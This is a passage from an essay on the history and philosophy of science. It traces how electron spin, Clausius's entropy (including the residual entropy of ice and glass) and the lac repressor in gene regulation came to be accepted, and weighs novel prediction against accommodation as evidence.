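Changing g could not solve the problem. A g of 1 gives the right doublet splitting, but every line would then split into three in a magnetic field, and the theory could not explain the anomalous Zeeman effect.

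Llewellyn Thomas, a 22-year-old student at Bohr's institute in Copenhagen, suggested that relativity might be responsible. Jackson (2009), in *Llewellyn Hilleth Thomas*, quotes his recollection that Hendrik Kramers, Bohr's assistant, expected only a very small correction and left him to work it out. Thomas did so over a weekend at Christmas 1925. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. To find the magnetic field that acts on the electron, we switch from the point of view of the nucleus to that of an observer travelling with the electron.
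2. The electron's path curves, so a moment later the observer must be travelling in a slightly different direction. Following the electron around its orbit takes a long series of such changes.
3. In relativity, two changes of velocity in different directions do not combine into a single change of velocity. They also leave a small rotation. The observer's axes therefore turn slowly relative to the nucleus, although nothing has twisted them.
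4. This turning goes the opposite way to the turning that the magnetic field causes. Both are proportional to the same electric force, so we can add them directly. If the field contributes g/2, the rotation contributes −1/2.
5. The total is (g − 1)/2. For g = 2 this is 1/2, where the earlier calculation had 1, so the doublet is half as wide.

The physicist Michael Fowler, in *Thomas Precession*, compares the third step to carrying an arrow over a globe. A walker starts at the North Pole with the arrow pointing along the route, walks down to the equator, goes a quarter of the way round it with the arrow still pointing south, and walks back up to the pole. The walker never turned the arrow, but it now points 90 degrees away from its original direction. An electron moving in a straight line would have no such rotation. *The Thomas Precession Factor in Spin-Orbit Interaction* (2003) explains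 the factor of one half using that case, in which a magnetic force cancels the electric one.

Uhlenbeck found it hard to believe that relativity could matter so much for such a slow electron, and he remembered that even Einstein was surprised. In a circular orbit at n = 2, the electron moves at about 1/274 of the speed of light. The relativistic correction is tiny, but it matters because the effect it corrects is also tiny. The magnetic field turns the spin by about 0.0048 degrees per orbit, and Thomas's rotation cancels half of that, about 0.0024 degrees.

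With g − 1 in place of g, the calculated gap for hydrogen becomes 0.365 per centimetre, as observed. The Zeeman patterns and the width of the doublets now both required g = 2, and Thomas had introduced no new adjustable number to make them agree.

### What Pauli conceded

The historian and mathematician Bartel van der Waerden, whom Gustafson quotes, found two main reasons for Pauli's resistance. One was the factor of two, and the other was that a rotating electron belonged to classical mechanics, while Pauli was convinced that two-valuedness was a quantum effect. Thomas had answered only the first objection, so Pauli conceded less than he suggested when he declared his "total surrender" in a letter to Bohr on 12 March 1926.

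Pauli accepted that the electron has its own angular momentum and magnetism but, as Giulini shows, he never accepted that anything in it turns. In 1929 he wrote that the picture of a rotating material body was not essential, and objected that the body's surface would have to move faster than light. He regarded spin as a mathematical property that describes how the electron's state changes when we rotate our point of view. In 1927 he had built this into quantum mechanics by giving the electron two wave functions, one for each value of the spin, although he still had to insert both g = 2 and Thomas's factor rather than derive them.

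Pauli said in his Nobel lecture that later work had partly confirmed his early doubts. Giulini thinks Pauli overstated his case in calling spin "not describable classically." If we define spin through rotations, as Pauli did, classical physics can describe it too, so the claim is true only on a narrow view of what counts as a classical system.

### Tests after most physicists were convinced

According to Uhlenbeck, physicists other than Pauli had more or less accepted spin by the time the *Nature* letter appeared. *Spinning Electrons* reprints a passage from January 1927 in which Ralph Fowler, who had supervised Thomas at Cambridge, wrote that the spinning electron had "brought order out of chaos" in atomic theory. A test on hydrogen, the simplest atom, followed in February.

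In the new quantum mechanics, the electron of an undisturbed hydrogen atom has no orbital angular momentum, so without spin the atom would not be magnetic, and a beam of such atoms would pass straight through a magnetic field. If the electron has spin, each atom should be a magnet with a strength of one Bohr magneton, the standard unit for atomic magnets, and should point in one of two directions. A magnetic field that is stronger on one side should therefore split the beam in two.

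*The Magnetic Moment of the Hydrogen Atom* (Phipps and Taylor, 1927) reported an experiment using the beam method that Stern and Gerlach had introduced with silver in 1922. Phipps and Taylor broke up hydrogen molecules with an electric discharge, let the atoms escape through three slits 0.015 millimetres wide, and sent them past a magnet onto glass coated with white molybdenum trioxide, which turns blue where hydrogen atoms strike it. After about four hours they could see two blue lines. From a deflection of 0.19 millimetres they calculated a magnetic strength 8% above one Bohr magneton, and they estimated the error at up to 10%.

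Some of the hydrogen also left an undeflected line in the middle, as atoms without magnetism would. Phipps and Taylor thought this line came from molecules excited by the discharge. They checked that ordinary hydrogen molecules at the same temperature left no mark even after 17 hours, but they did not test excited ones.

The result also fitted Bohr's original theory, in which the hydrogen electron has one unit of orbital angular momentum, giving the atom one Bohr magneton without any spin. Phipps and Taylor described their finding as in harmony with Bohr's conclusions. Their experiment therefore ruled out the new quantum mechanics without spin, but it could not distinguish spin from Bohr's orbital motion. It supports spin only if there are other reasons to prefer the new mechanics. The outcome was not a great surprise either, because beams of silver, sodium and potassium had already split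 in the same way.

Paul Dirac's equation of 1928 supported spin differently, by making it follow from other principles. Relativity links energy E, momentum p and mass m through E² = p²c² + m²c⁴, where c is the speed of light. Dirac wanted an equation in which E appeared only to the first power, as the general theory of quantum mechanics required, so he wrote

E = c(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + α₃p₃) + βmc²

and asked what α₁, α₂, α₃ and β would have to be for the square of this expression to give back the relativistic formula. Each of them must equal 1 when squared, and unwanted terms such as α₁α₂ + α₂α₁ must be zero. No ordinary numbers can do this, because it would require 2α₁α₂ = 0 when neither factor is zero. Matrices (square tables of numbers) can, because multiplying them in a different order can change the sign of the result. The smallest that work here have four rows and four columns, so the electron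 needs four wave functions. At low speeds two of them become negligible, and the remaining two correspond to Pauli's pair.

Spin then appears when we ask what stays constant as the electron moves around a nucleus. The orbital angular momentum changes, but the total stays constant if we add a contribution that always measures +ħ/2 or −ħ/2 along any chosen direction. For a slow electron in a magnetic field B, the equation also gives an extra energy of (eħ/2m)σ·B, where e is the size of the electron's charge and σ stands for the three matrices that represent the direction of spin. That is the energy of a magnet with a strength of one Bohr magneton. Since the spin angular momentum is ħ/2, g is 2, and the equation also gives Thomas's factor.

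Dirac said in the abstract of his 1928 paper that the equation explained all these doublings "without further assumption" for a point electron. He still saw a good deal of truth in the spinning model as a first approximation. *Uniqueness of spin 1/2* (Petrov, 2026) reports that Dirac claimed in 1977 to have been looking for the equation of a spinless particle, which he thought would be the simplest kind, and to have been very surprised by the result. He may have remembered more surprise than he felt, since the abstract presents the doublings as something the equation was meant to explain. But he did not put spin or g = 2 into the equation.

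Pauli's non-relativistic equation gives g = 2, as Dirac's equation does, if we introduce the magnetic field in the standard way. Giulini therefore calls it a myth that only Dirac's equation naturally predicts this value, although people often conclude that spin is a consequence of relativity.

The real value of g is slightly above 2. In 1948 Julian Schwinger calculated that the electron's interaction with its own electromagnetic field should raise g to about 2.0023. In 2023 Xing Fan, Gerald Gabrielse and colleagues measured g on a single trapped electron by comparing how fast its spin turns with how fast it circles in a magnetic field. They found 2.00231930436118, with an uncertainty of 26 in the last two digits. Their result matches the value Giulini quoted in 2007 to eleven decimal places and agrees with the calculated value to about one part in a trillion. A closer comparison is difficult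 because the calculation needs the strength of the electromagnetic force, and the two best measurements of that strength disagree slightly.

### Did it matter that the results were already known?

Most of the results that persuaded physicists to accept spin were already known when it was proposed. Many scientists and philosophers think that a concept gains more support from novel predictions, which are consequences that nobody used in constructing it, than from accommodation, which means fitting it to known results. Some of the evidence for spin falls between the two, because Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit knew about the results but did not build them into the concept.

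| Result | Known before October 1925? | Used to construct the concept? |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous Zeeman patterns | Yes | Yes |
| Alkali levels come in pairs | Yes | Yes |
| "Forbidden" helium line | Yes | Not directly |
| Width of the doublets | Yes | No |
| Two beams of hydrogen atoms | No | No |
| Value of g beyond 2.00 | No | No |

The Zeeman patterns show why people distrust accommodation. Landé had chosen the core's g to fit them, and Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit took over the same number and formula. Both accounts therefore fitted the patterns equally well, so the patterns gave no reason to prefer a spinning electron to a magnetic core. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober describe a related danger, that someone who adjusts a theory until it matches a set of data may match the accidents in the data as well as the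 real pattern. A correct prediction about new data is evidence that this has not happened.

Patrick Maher made another argument for prediction in 1988. In his example, one person correctly predicts 99 coin tosses, and another writes down the same 99 results afterwards. Both then predict the hundredth toss. We would trust the first person much more, because the earlier successes suggest a reliable method. But this argument needs a long run of successes, and a single correct prediction may mean little. As a student, Goudsmit guessed a formula for doublets, and two and a half years later Robert Millikan reached the same formula, supported by new measurements. Goudsmit did not think he deserved much credit for being first, because he had only guessed the formula and Millikan had reasons for it.

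John Maynard Keynes, by contrast, argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that it makes no difference whether someone proposes a hypothesis before or after examining the evidence, because support depends only on how the two are related. The history of spin provides an awkward case for anyone who disagrees. Goudsmit suspected that Kronig had not known about the forbidden helium line. If Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit had used the line to construct their version of spin, it would be a novel prediction for Kronig and an accommodation for them. Anyone who disagrees with Keynes would then have to say that the line supports Kronig's rotating electron more strongly than theirs, although the two ideas are the same.

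Physicists accepted spin without waiting for new phenomena. Bohr was campaigning for it in December 1925, and Pauli dropped his opposition three months later, almost a year before the hydrogen beam experiment. Pauli changed his mind because of the width of the doublets, which spectroscopists had measured long before.

That width was good evidence because nobody had been able to adjust the concept to fit it. The Zeeman patterns had already fixed g at 2, and relativity fixed Thomas's correction. If the measured gap in hydrogen had been 0.73 per centimetre, the correction would have ruined the agreement and counted against spin. This suggests that novel predictions usually deserve more weight because they rule out such adjustment, and that an old result can deserve as much once we have checked how the theorist arrived at the concept and found that there was nothing to adjust.

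Even the doublets leave some room for doubt. Thomas looked for a missing effect because the calculated width was wrong. If the faulty calculation had matched the measurements, physicists might have left the mistake in place for years, since people who look for errors only after a disappointing result tend to stop once the numbers agree. Dirac's equation removed most of this doubt because it gives the corrected width directly, without a separate step in which someone could look for a factor of two.

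## Entropy: accepted for consistent mathematics and agreeing measurements

Entropy is a property of matter, like energy or volume, and is measured in joules per kelvin (J/K). Kelvins are degrees counted from absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. Nobody can see or feel entropy, and no instrument reads it directly. The German physicist Rudolf Clausius deduced in 1854 that such a property must exist, and he named it in 1865. The most demanding measurements followed only in the 1920s and 1930s. By contrast, Dirac derived electron spin after most physicists had already accepted it on numerical evidence.

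### A sum that always comes to zero

A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to something cold. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work the best possible engine could do. He imagined a reversible cycle, one that runs so gently that a tiny change would make it go backwards. Suppose the engine contains one mole (about 6 × 10²³ atoms) of an ideal monatomic gas, which thin helium closely resembles, and works between 600 K and 300 K:

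1. The gas touches the hot body and doubles its volume. It absorbs 3,458 joules, which keep it at 600 K while it expands.
2. We insulate the gas, and it expands further until it has cooled to 300 K.
3. The gas touches the cold body while we compress it to half its volume. It gives off 1,729 joules and stays at 300 K.
4. We insulate the gas again and compress it until it is back at 600 K and its original volume.

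The volume doubles in step 1, and it halves in step 3 because the two insulated steps change it by the same factor, 2.83. (Theorists first derived the rule for insulated gases from the mistaken theory that heat is an indestructible fluid.) The engine therefore absorbs twice as much heat as it gives off, at twice the temperature. Heat divided by temperature is 5.763 J/K for both, and heat given off counts as negative, so the sum is zero.

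Clausius showed that the substance in the engine makes no difference by using the principle that heat never passes from a colder to a warmer body unless something else changes as well. MacTutor's *Rudolf Clausius and the Science of Thermodynamics* quotes this principle from his 1854 paper. Suppose an engine filled with steam turned more of its heat into work than the gas engine does. We could use that work to drive the gas engine backwards, as a refrigerator, and together they would move heat from cold to hot with no other effect. This would violate the principle, so all reversible engines working between the same two temperatures follow the same rule.

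A more complicated reversible cycle may exchange heat at many temperatures. We can divide it into a large number of narrow Carnot cycles whose shared edges cancel, so its sum is zero too. William Thomson wrote down the sum for a list of separate temperatures in 1854. Saslow (2020), in *A History of Thermodynamics*, credits Clausius with the crucial step later that year, when he let the temperature vary continuously:

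∮ dQ/T = 0

Here dQ is a small amount of heat the system absorbs, T is the temperature at which it absorbs that heat, and the circle means that we add up dQ/T around a complete reversible cycle.

This equation proves that the system has a property nobody had noticed. If two reversible routes connect states A and B, going out by one and back by the other completes a cycle, so the total is zero. Both routes must therefore give the same total from A to B. Because that total depends only on the two states, we can pick a starting state, give it any value, and assign every other state a definite number. Similarly, surveyors can give every place on a hill a height because the climbs and descents on any round trip cancel. Clausius, in *Concerning Several Conveniently Applicable Forms for the Main Equations* (1865), called this number S and named it entropy, from a Greek word for transformation.

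### One gas, two routes

Heat fails the same test. Suppose one mole of the gas starts at 300 K, doubles its volume, and ends at 300 K. It can expand at a constant 300 K. Alternatively, we can heat it at constant pressure to 600 K, which doubles its volume, and then cool it to 300 K at constant volume.

When the temperature changes during a step, we have to divide each small amount of heat by the temperature at that moment. Adding the results gives C ln(T₂/T₁), where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures at the start and end of the step, and C is the heat capacity, the heat needed to warm the gas by one kelvin. For this gas, C is 5R/2 at constant pressure and 3R/2 at constant volume, where R is the gas constant, 8.314 J/K per mole.

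| Step | Heat absorbed (J) | Entropy change (J/K) |
|---|---|---|
| **Route 1:** expand at 300 K | 1,729 | 5.763 |
| **Route 2:** heat at constant pressure | 6,236 | 14.408 |
| **Route 2:** cool at constant volume | −3,742 | −8.645 |
| **Route 2:** total | 2,494 | 5.763 |

The net heat is about 1,730 J on one route and 2,490 J on the other, so the gas does not contain a definite amount of heat. The entropy change is R ln 2, or 5.76 J/K, on both routes.

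Entropy also applies to irreversible changes. If we open a valve and let the gas rush into an empty container of equal size, it absorbs no heat and does no work. It still ends at 300 K with twice the volume, so its entropy has risen by 5.76 J/K. Clausius showed that the entropy of an isolated system never falls. This explains why the gas does not return to the first container on its own, even though its return would not violate conservation of energy.

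The derivation also settled how to measure temperature. Thomson wanted to base a scale on the efficiency of heat engines, and he proposed two versions, one the logarithm of the other. Saslow points out that efficiency alone is not enough to choose between them. We can choose using Clausius's sum, because the two contributions in the Carnot cycle above no longer cancel if we replace T with T². They cancel only if we divide the heat by temperature on the ideal-gas scale, though the degree can be any size.

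In *The Mechanical Theory of Heat* (1867), Clausius admitted that many passages in his papers were hard to understand, partly because he had used an unusual kind of differential equation. According to Saslow, even the physicist James Clerk Maxwell misunderstood entropy at first, because he had picked up a colleague's mistake.

### The concept people could picture

Three years before he named entropy, Clausius introduced disgregation, a quantity that is much easier to imagine. It measured how widely a body's particles are dispersed, so a liquid has more of it than a solid, and a vapour has more than a liquid. *Clausius' Disgregation* (Pellegrino, Ghibaudi and Cerruti, 2015) argues that he needed disgregation to extend his law beyond closed cycles.

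Clausius defined a change in disgregation as the work that heat can do in a reversible change, divided by the temperature. This work included exterior work, such as pushing a piston, which is easy to measure, and interior work, which pulls the particles apart against the forces between them. Nobody could measure the interior work or the "heat actually contained in the body", which his law also needed. Maxwell remarked that we know how much energy enters and leaves a body, but not what form it takes "in the privacy of bodies".

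Entropy was the sum of two terms, one for the heat contained in the body and one for its disgregation. In an ideal gas we can calculate them separately, because the particles do not attract one another and there is no interior work. For one mole of the monatomic gas, the change in entropy is

ΔS = (3R/2) ln(T₂/T₁) + R ln(V₂/V₁)

where V is the volume. The first term comes from the heat and the second is the change in disgregation. In water or iron nobody could separate the two, but anyone with a heater and a thermometer could measure their sum.

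Scientists could therefore use entropy without agreeing about what happens inside matter. Clausius believed that heat is the motion of particles, but he wrote that he had kept this idea out of his early papers so that his general conclusions would not depend on it. When better models of matter replaced his, scientists dropped disgregation along with the old model but kept entropy. Pellegrino and colleagues mention that disgregation may also have been dropped because it had led Clausius to a wrong result about heat capacities, and he removed it from the second edition of his book.

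The chemist August Horstmann used disgregation to study chemical reactions, and the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs thought later work had shown that Clausius's ideas about it were largely correct. But disgregation had no measuring procedure of its own, so experimenters could do little with it.

### What the mathematics could not supply

Clausius proved that if his premises are true, entropy exists and has the same value however a system reached its present state, but his proof cannot show that the premises are true. If heat were an indestructible fluid, the heat absorbed in any cycle would equal the heat given off, and the same argument would prove that every body contains a definite amount of heat. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked with such a quantity. His conclusions followed from his premise, but experiments that turned work into heat showed that the premise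 was false.

A quantity can also be well defined without being important. T²/V has a definite value for every state of a gas and returns to its starting value after every cycle, but nobody has any use for it. Entropy is important because it never falls in an isolated system, a rule based on experience with engines, ice and hot bodies.

The proof gives only differences in entropy, just as a survey of a hill gives only differences in height until someone chooses a zero level. In 1906 Max Planck still thought that the constant needed to fix absolute values of entropy had no physical meaning. That same year Walther Nernst, who studied chemical reactions at low temperatures, proposed a theorem that changed this view. *Distinguishing between Clausius, Boltzmann and Pauling Entropies of Frozen Non-Equilibrium States* (Feistel, 2019) recounts that by 1911 Planck had concluded that physicists could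 set the entropy of a pure solid or liquid at absolute zero to zero. This became known as the third law of thermodynamics, which chemists later restricted to perfect crystals.

Once entropy had a fixed starting point, experimenters could measure the total entropy of a substance. They cooled it as far as they could, warmed it in small steps, divided the heat added at each step by the temperature, and added up the results.

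### Counting arrangements

In the 1870s the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann connected entropy with the number of ways in which particles can produce the same visible state. A gas with a given volume and energy could have its molecules in an enormous number of different positions, moving at different speeds. If W is the number of these detailed arrangements, then

S = k ln W

where k is the gas constant divided by the number of particles in a mole. According to Feistel, Planck was the first to publish the equation in this general form, since Boltzmann had dealt only with ideal gases. The logarithm is there because the numbers of arrangements of two separate systems multiply, while their entropies add.

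For the gas that doubles its volume, this definition gives the same result as Clausius's, but the calculation uses no heat and no engine. Each of the gas's N molecules has twice as much room, so the number of arrangements grows by a factor of 2ᴺ. The entropy therefore rises by k ln 2ᴺ = Nk ln 2, which for one mole is R ln 2.

In 1872 Boltzmann had made the stronger claim that collisions between molecules must drive a gas towards its maximum entropy. Josef Loschmidt, a colleague in Vienna, objected in 1876 that the laws of mechanics work equally well backwards. If we could reverse the velocity of every molecule in a gas that had just spread out, the molecules would retrace their paths and the entropy would fall, so mechanics alone cannot rule out a decrease.

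Boltzmann replied in 1877 that such reversed states exist but are extremely rare. If a box holds only 100 gas molecules, the chance of finding them all in the left half is about 1 in 10³⁰, and a mole of gas has 6 × 10²³ molecules. His earlier argument had also assumed that the velocities of molecules about to collide are unrelated, which is false for a gas whose molecules have all had their velocities reversed.

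Ernst Zermelo, Planck's assistant in Berlin, raised another objection in 1896. Henri Poincaré had proved that a mechanical system with a fixed energy, confined to a limited space, will almost always eventually return as close as we like to its starting state. A gas that has spread out must therefore eventually gather together again. Boltzmann accepted this, but calculated that writing down the waiting time for even a small container of gas would take trillions of digits.

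Neither objection undermined the entropy that engineers and chemists measured, since Clausius's proof doesn't involve molecules. Zermelo trusted the law of increasing entropy and doubted that mechanics could explain it. The exchange did change the law, because if entropy measures the number of arrangements, a fall in entropy is overwhelmingly improbable rather than impossible.

Boltzmann's replies left a problem that physicists still discuss. Counting arrangements suggests that a gas will probably be more spread out in the future, but also that it was probably more spread out in the past. To explain why entropy was lower yesterday, we also have to assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy.

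Planck had shared Zermelo's doubts, but in 1900 he used Boltzmann's counting to explain the light that hot bodies emit. This gave him values for k and Planck's constant, h. In 1912 Otto Sackur and Hugo Tetrode used h to calculate the absolute entropy of a gas of single atoms. *On the 100th anniversary of the Sackur-Tetrode equation* (2011) describes how they tested the result on mercury. Entropy determines the pressure at which a liquid and its vapour are in balance, so Sackur calculated that pressure and compared it with measurements. Tetrode instead calculated the value of h that best fit the mercury data. It was close to the value from hot bodies, even though the two phenomena seem unrelated.

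### Entropy from heat and entropy from light

The American chemist William Giauque, who later won a Nobel Prize for such research, turned these comparisons into a systematic test. A molecule can rotate and vibrate only with certain energies, and the lines in its spectrum show the gaps between them. A chemist can use these gaps to work out how many states are available to the molecules at a given temperature, and so calculate the gas's entropy without measuring any heat.

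Hydrogen chloride shows how the two methods compare. Nils Walter, a chemist at the University of Michigan, adds up the heat measurements for one mole warmed from absolute zero to 298 K:

| Stage | Entropy gained (J/K) |
|---|---|
| Solid, 0 to 16 K (extrapolated) | 1.3 |
| Solid, 16 to 98 K | 29.5 |
| Change of crystal form at 98 K | 12.1 |
| Solid, 98 to 159 K | 21.1 |
| Melting at 159 K | 12.6 |
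| Liquid, 159 to 188 K | 9.9 |
| Boiling at 188 K | 85.9 |
| Gas, 188 to 298 K | 13.5 |
| Total | 185.9 |

In the other method, the Sackur-Tetrode equation gives 153.7 J/K for the molecules' movement through space. The lines in the infrared spectrum are about 21 waves per centimetre apart, which gives another 33.2 J/K for rotation. Vibration adds almost nothing at this temperature. The total of 186.9 J/K matches the standard value in eCampusOntario's *Appendix 5 Thermodynamic Data* and is half a per cent above the sum from heat measurements.

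This agreement is strong evidence because the two methods can go wrong in different ways. A leaky container or a faulty thermometer would spoil the heat measurements but not the spectrum, and assigning spectral lines to the wrong energy levels would not affect the heat measurements. The methods also depend on different theories. The heat method uses Clausius's definition and the third law, while the spectroscopic method uses quantum mechanics and Boltzmann's count. If entropy were only a convenient number in the theory of engines, we would have no reason to expect that it could be calculated from the spacing of infrared lines.

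Agreement between the two methods cannot reveal an error they share. For example, neither result includes the entropy from the different orientations of atomic nuclei. Chemists leave this entropy out by convention because it normally persists at the lowest temperatures they reach and cancels out in chemical reactions.

Giauque found agreement for oxygen too. *William Francis Giauque* (Pitzer and Shirley, 1996) describes how he then investigated faint lines in the oxygen spectrum that nobody could explain. He suggested that they came from molecules containing a heavier kind of oxygen atom, although the leading authority on such atoms insisted that oxygen had only one kind. Giauque's calculations predicted more lines than the published data contained. He asked one of the spectroscopists for the faint lines left out of the data, and most were where he expected.

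### The missing entropy of ice

The two methods disagreed for water. In 1933 Giauque and Muriel Ashley calculated the entropy of water vapour from its spectrum and found about 4 J/K per mole more than heat measurements gave. They suggested that some of the molecules in ice keep rotating even near absolute zero. Heat measurements would miss the entropy of that rotation, which should be ¾R ln 2, or 4.3 J/K per mole.

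The chemist Linus Pauling had a different explanation. In ice each oxygen atom has four oxygen neighbours at the corners of a tetrahedron, with one hydrogen atom on the line to each neighbour. The hydrogen does not sit in the middle of the line but lies closer to one end. Water contains very few charged fragments, so each oxygen must keep exactly two hydrogens close to it. Many patterns satisfy these rules, and Pauling (1935), in *The Structure and Entropy of Ice and of Other Crystals*, proposed that ice freezes into one of them at random. He counted the patterns for N molecules as follows:

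1. A molecule points its two hydrogens towards two of its four neighbours. There are six ways to choose two out of four.
2. Each neighbour also has two hydrogens for its four directions, so the chance that it has left a particular line free is ½.
3. Both lines must be free, which has a chance of ½ × ½ = ¼. That leaves an average of 6 × ¼ = 3/2 ways for each molecule.
4. The total is therefore W = (3/2)ᴺ, and the entropy of one mole is k ln W = R ln(3/2) = 3.37 J/K.

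Pauling checked this by counting a second way. N molecules have 2N lines between neighbours, and each hydrogen can sit near either end of its line, which gives 2²ᴺ = 4ᴺ patterns. Around any one oxygen, the four hydrogens can be near or far in 16 ways, and only 6 of these put exactly two near. Keeping 6/16 of the patterns for every oxygen gives (4 × 6/16)ᴺ, which is again (3/2)ᴺ. Both counts are approximate because they treat the molecules as independent, although the lines form closed rings. In 1966 John Nagle calculated a more exact figure of 1.507 per molecule, which raises the entropy only to 3.41 J/K.

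Giauque and John Stout meanwhile measured the heat capacity of ice again. UCSB lecture slides reproduce pages of their 1936 paper. They used water with three parts per million of impurities and took six and a half days to cool the ice to 90 K, in case slower cooling gave the molecules time to settle into a regular pattern.

| | Missing entropy (J/K per mole) |
|---|---|
| Perfectly ordered ice | 0 |
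| Rotating molecules | 4.3 |
| Pauling's count | 3.37 |
| Measurements available to Pauling | 3.6 |
| Giauque and Stout | 3.4 ± 0.2 |

The new value was closer to Pauling's than the old one was, and it ruled out the explanation Giauque had proposed. The gap was already known when Pauling explained it, but he had no number he could adjust to fit it. J. D. Bernal and Ralph Fowler had proposed the rules for the hydrogens in 1933, and the number 3/2 follows from those rules if every pattern they allow is equally likely.

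The theory of entropy explains why the two methods disagree. Heat measurements register only changes in entropy as a substance warms up. If ice is already disordered at the lowest temperature, the experimenter starts from zero when the true starting value is 3.4 J/K. The spectrum of the vapour gives the full amount. The disagreement strengthened the concept because someone who knew nothing about heat capacities could calculate the size of the disagreement from the positions of hydrogen atoms. Without such an explanation, it would probably have suggested that the two methods were measuring different things.

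Leftover disorder cannot excuse every failed comparison. It can make the result from heat measurements too low but not too high, and the size of the gap must match a structure supported by other evidence. Carbon monoxide matches less well than ice, so it provides weaker support. If its molecules can freeze facing either way, the gap should be R ln 2, or 5.8 J/K, but Walter gives the actual value as 4.2. Chemists can say that some of the molecules lined up before they froze in place, but that explanation would fit any gap between 0 and 5.8.

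In the 1980s, Hiroshi Suga's group in Japan tested the explanation for ice more directly. If disordered hydrogens cause the gap, arranging them in a regular pattern should remove it. The group added a trace of potassium hydroxide to ice, which helps the hydrogens move. At 72 K the hydrogens settled into an ordered pattern, and the heat released accounted for about two thirds of the missing entropy.

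Chemists also used entropy to investigate unknown structures. Pauling could not tell whether the hydrogen in potassium hydrogen fluoride sits midway between two fluorine atoms or closer to one. He pointed out that measuring the entropy would settle the question, since two possible positions would leave a gap of R ln 2. Edgar Westrum and Kenneth Pitzer later found no gap, which meant the hydrogen is in the middle.

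### The dispute about glass

A glass is a liquid that became too stiff to flow before its molecules could form a crystal. In the early 1920s Giauque found that glassy glycerol at low temperature has about 23 J/K more entropy per mole than crystalline glycerol. Physicists disagree about whether this extra entropy is real.

Takada, Conradt and Richet (2015), in *Residual entropy and structural disorder in glass*, describe two views of the entropy of a glass. On the conventional view, entropy reflects all the arrangements in which the glass could have frozen, so some remains at absolute zero. On the kinetic view, only the arrangements that the glass passes through while someone observes it count. A cold glass is stuck in one arrangement, and because ln 1 is 0, no entropy remains. Takada and colleagues defend the conventional view, arguing that entropy should not depend on how long anyone watches.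 They still consider the kinetic view useful for understanding how a liquid slows down as it turns to glass.

Measurement has not settled the matter, partly because Clausius's definition requires a reversible route between states, and a liquid does not turn into glass reversibly. The glass that forms depends on how fast the liquid cools. The possible arrangements of a glass are also harder to count than those Pauling counted for ice. But the kinetic view creates a problem for ice as well, since an ice crystal at 10 K is also stuck in a single arrangement.

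Feistel proposes dividing entropy into three quantities. Clausius's entropy would be the one that experimenters obtain from heat measurements, and it would always be zero at absolute zero. Boltzmann's would count all possible arrangements, including those that don't affect the heat capacity. The two are equal in most substances at equilibrium. They differ in ice and glass, and Feistel treats the difference as the third quantity, which he names after Pauling. This removes the contradiction, but it also means that heat measurements and spectra agree for hydrogen chloride because two different quantities happen to be equal there.

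## Gene regulation: the repressor accepted through intervention

Biologists came to accept the repressor, the product of gene i that shuts off synthesis of the lactose enzyme, by intervening on genes in bacteria. In the 1950s they could put a gene into a living cell, damage it or supply a second copy, and see how the cell responded. François Jacob and Jacques Monod shared a Nobel Prize for their work on gene regulation in 1965, a year before anyone isolated a repressor. Nobody can intervene on a gas's entropy alone in this way, because it depends on the gas's temperature, volume and the rest of its state.

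### An enzyme that appears on demand

In 1940 Monod was growing bacteria on pairs of sugars. He recalled in *From enzymatic adaptation to allosteric transitions* (1965) that with some pairs the bacteria grew, stopped completely and then grew again. They were using up one sugar before making the enzymes for the other. Lactose raises a cell's stock of β-galactosidase, the enzyme that digests lactose, from a few molecules to several thousand (Lewis 2005, *The lac repressor*).

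Biologists call this enzyme induction. Monod concluded that inducers act on an unidentified part of the cell other than the enzyme. His group had found two problems with the obvious guess, that the inducer fits into the enzyme, or into an inactive form of it, and turns it into the working version. First, experiments with radioactive labels showed that the cell builds the enzyme from scratch out of amino acids. Second, substances that fitted the enzyme well were not always good inducers. The enzyme easily digests phenyl-galactoside, for example, which induces nothing. Some thiogalactosides, relatives of lactose that contain sulphur, are powerful inducers although the enzyme cannot break them down.

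Monod liked the idea that constitutive mutants, which make the enzyme all the time, produce their own inducer, because then one mechanism could explain how cells make every enzyme. Normal cells make many enzymes without an inducer from outside, and internal inducers could explain those too.

Monod and Germaine Cohen-Bazire tested the idea of an internal inducer on an enzyme that bacteria use to make the amino acid tryptophan. If such an inducer switched the enzyme on, a similar substance should block the inducer's action. They added tryptophan, and the cells stopped making the enzyme, as predicted. But the cells had stopped because tryptophan was plentiful, and there was no internal inducer. Monod called this the first known example of a repressible system, "discovered, it turned out, as proof of a false hypothesis".

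By the mid-1950s Monod's group had also identified some of the genes. Gene z determines the structure of the enzyme, and gene y determines the structure of a protein that carries lactose into the cell. A single constitutive mutation switched on both proteins and a third, so it had to lie in a separate gene, which they called i. Geneticists write i⁺ for the normal version and i⁻ for the constitutive one. Similarly, z⁺ produces working enzyme and z⁻ does not.

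### The mating experiment

Arthur Pardee, an American biochemist, spent a year in Paris working with Jacob and Monod to find out what happens when a cell has both versions of i. If i⁻ makes an inducer, one copy of i⁻ should be enough to keep the cell making the enzyme. If i⁺ instead makes a repressor, one copy of i⁺ should be enough to stop production.

Bacteria normally have one copy of each gene, but some strains mate. A male slowly injects its chromosome into a female, always starting from the same point. In *Genetics of the bacterial cell*, Jacob describes Elie Wollman's idea of interrupting this process with a kitchen blender, which let the two of them work out when each gene arrives. The male passes on hardly anything except DNA, so the genes arrive in a cell whose proteins and small molecules almost all come from the female.

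Pardee, Jacob and Monod crossed i⁺z⁺ males with i⁻z⁻ females, and i⁻z⁻ males with i⁺z⁺ females, without adding an inducer. Neither type of parent could make working enzyme on its own, since the i⁺z⁺ cells had no inducer and the i⁻z⁻ cells had no working z, so any enzyme had to come from mated cells. Those cells had the same genes in both crosses and differed only in what the female already contained.

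| Cross | Prediction if i⁻ makes an inducer | Prediction if i⁺ makes a repressor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| i⁺z⁺ male, i⁻z⁻ female | Enzyme at once, without stopping | Enzyme at once, then a stop | Enzyme within minutes, then a stop after about two hours |
| i⁻z⁻ male, i⁺z⁺ female | Enzyme after a delay | No enzyme | No enzyme |

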